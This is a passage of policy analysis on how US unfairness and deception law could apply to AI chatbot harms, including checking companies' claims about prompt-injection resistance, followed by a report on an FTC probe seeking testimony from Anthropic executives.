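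A practice is unfair under US law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to the expected-harm calculation for ordinary and vulnerable users. Many small injuries can add up to a substantial one, the product's benefits count in its favor, and a 13-year-old in crisis is less able to avoid harm than a healthy adult. The test fits harm from attackers less well, because the victim of a cyberattack is often not the chatbot company's customer.

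The rule against deception can cover either measure, depending on what the company promised. Investigators can use ordinary accounts to check a promise to parents that they will receive an alert, but they would have to attack an assistant to check a claim to businesses that it is safe from prompt injection. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to word their claims carefully, such as by publishing a success rate with the attacker's budget, but it could also lead them to publish fewer numbers.

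The inquiry had produced no public findings by early December 2026. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.
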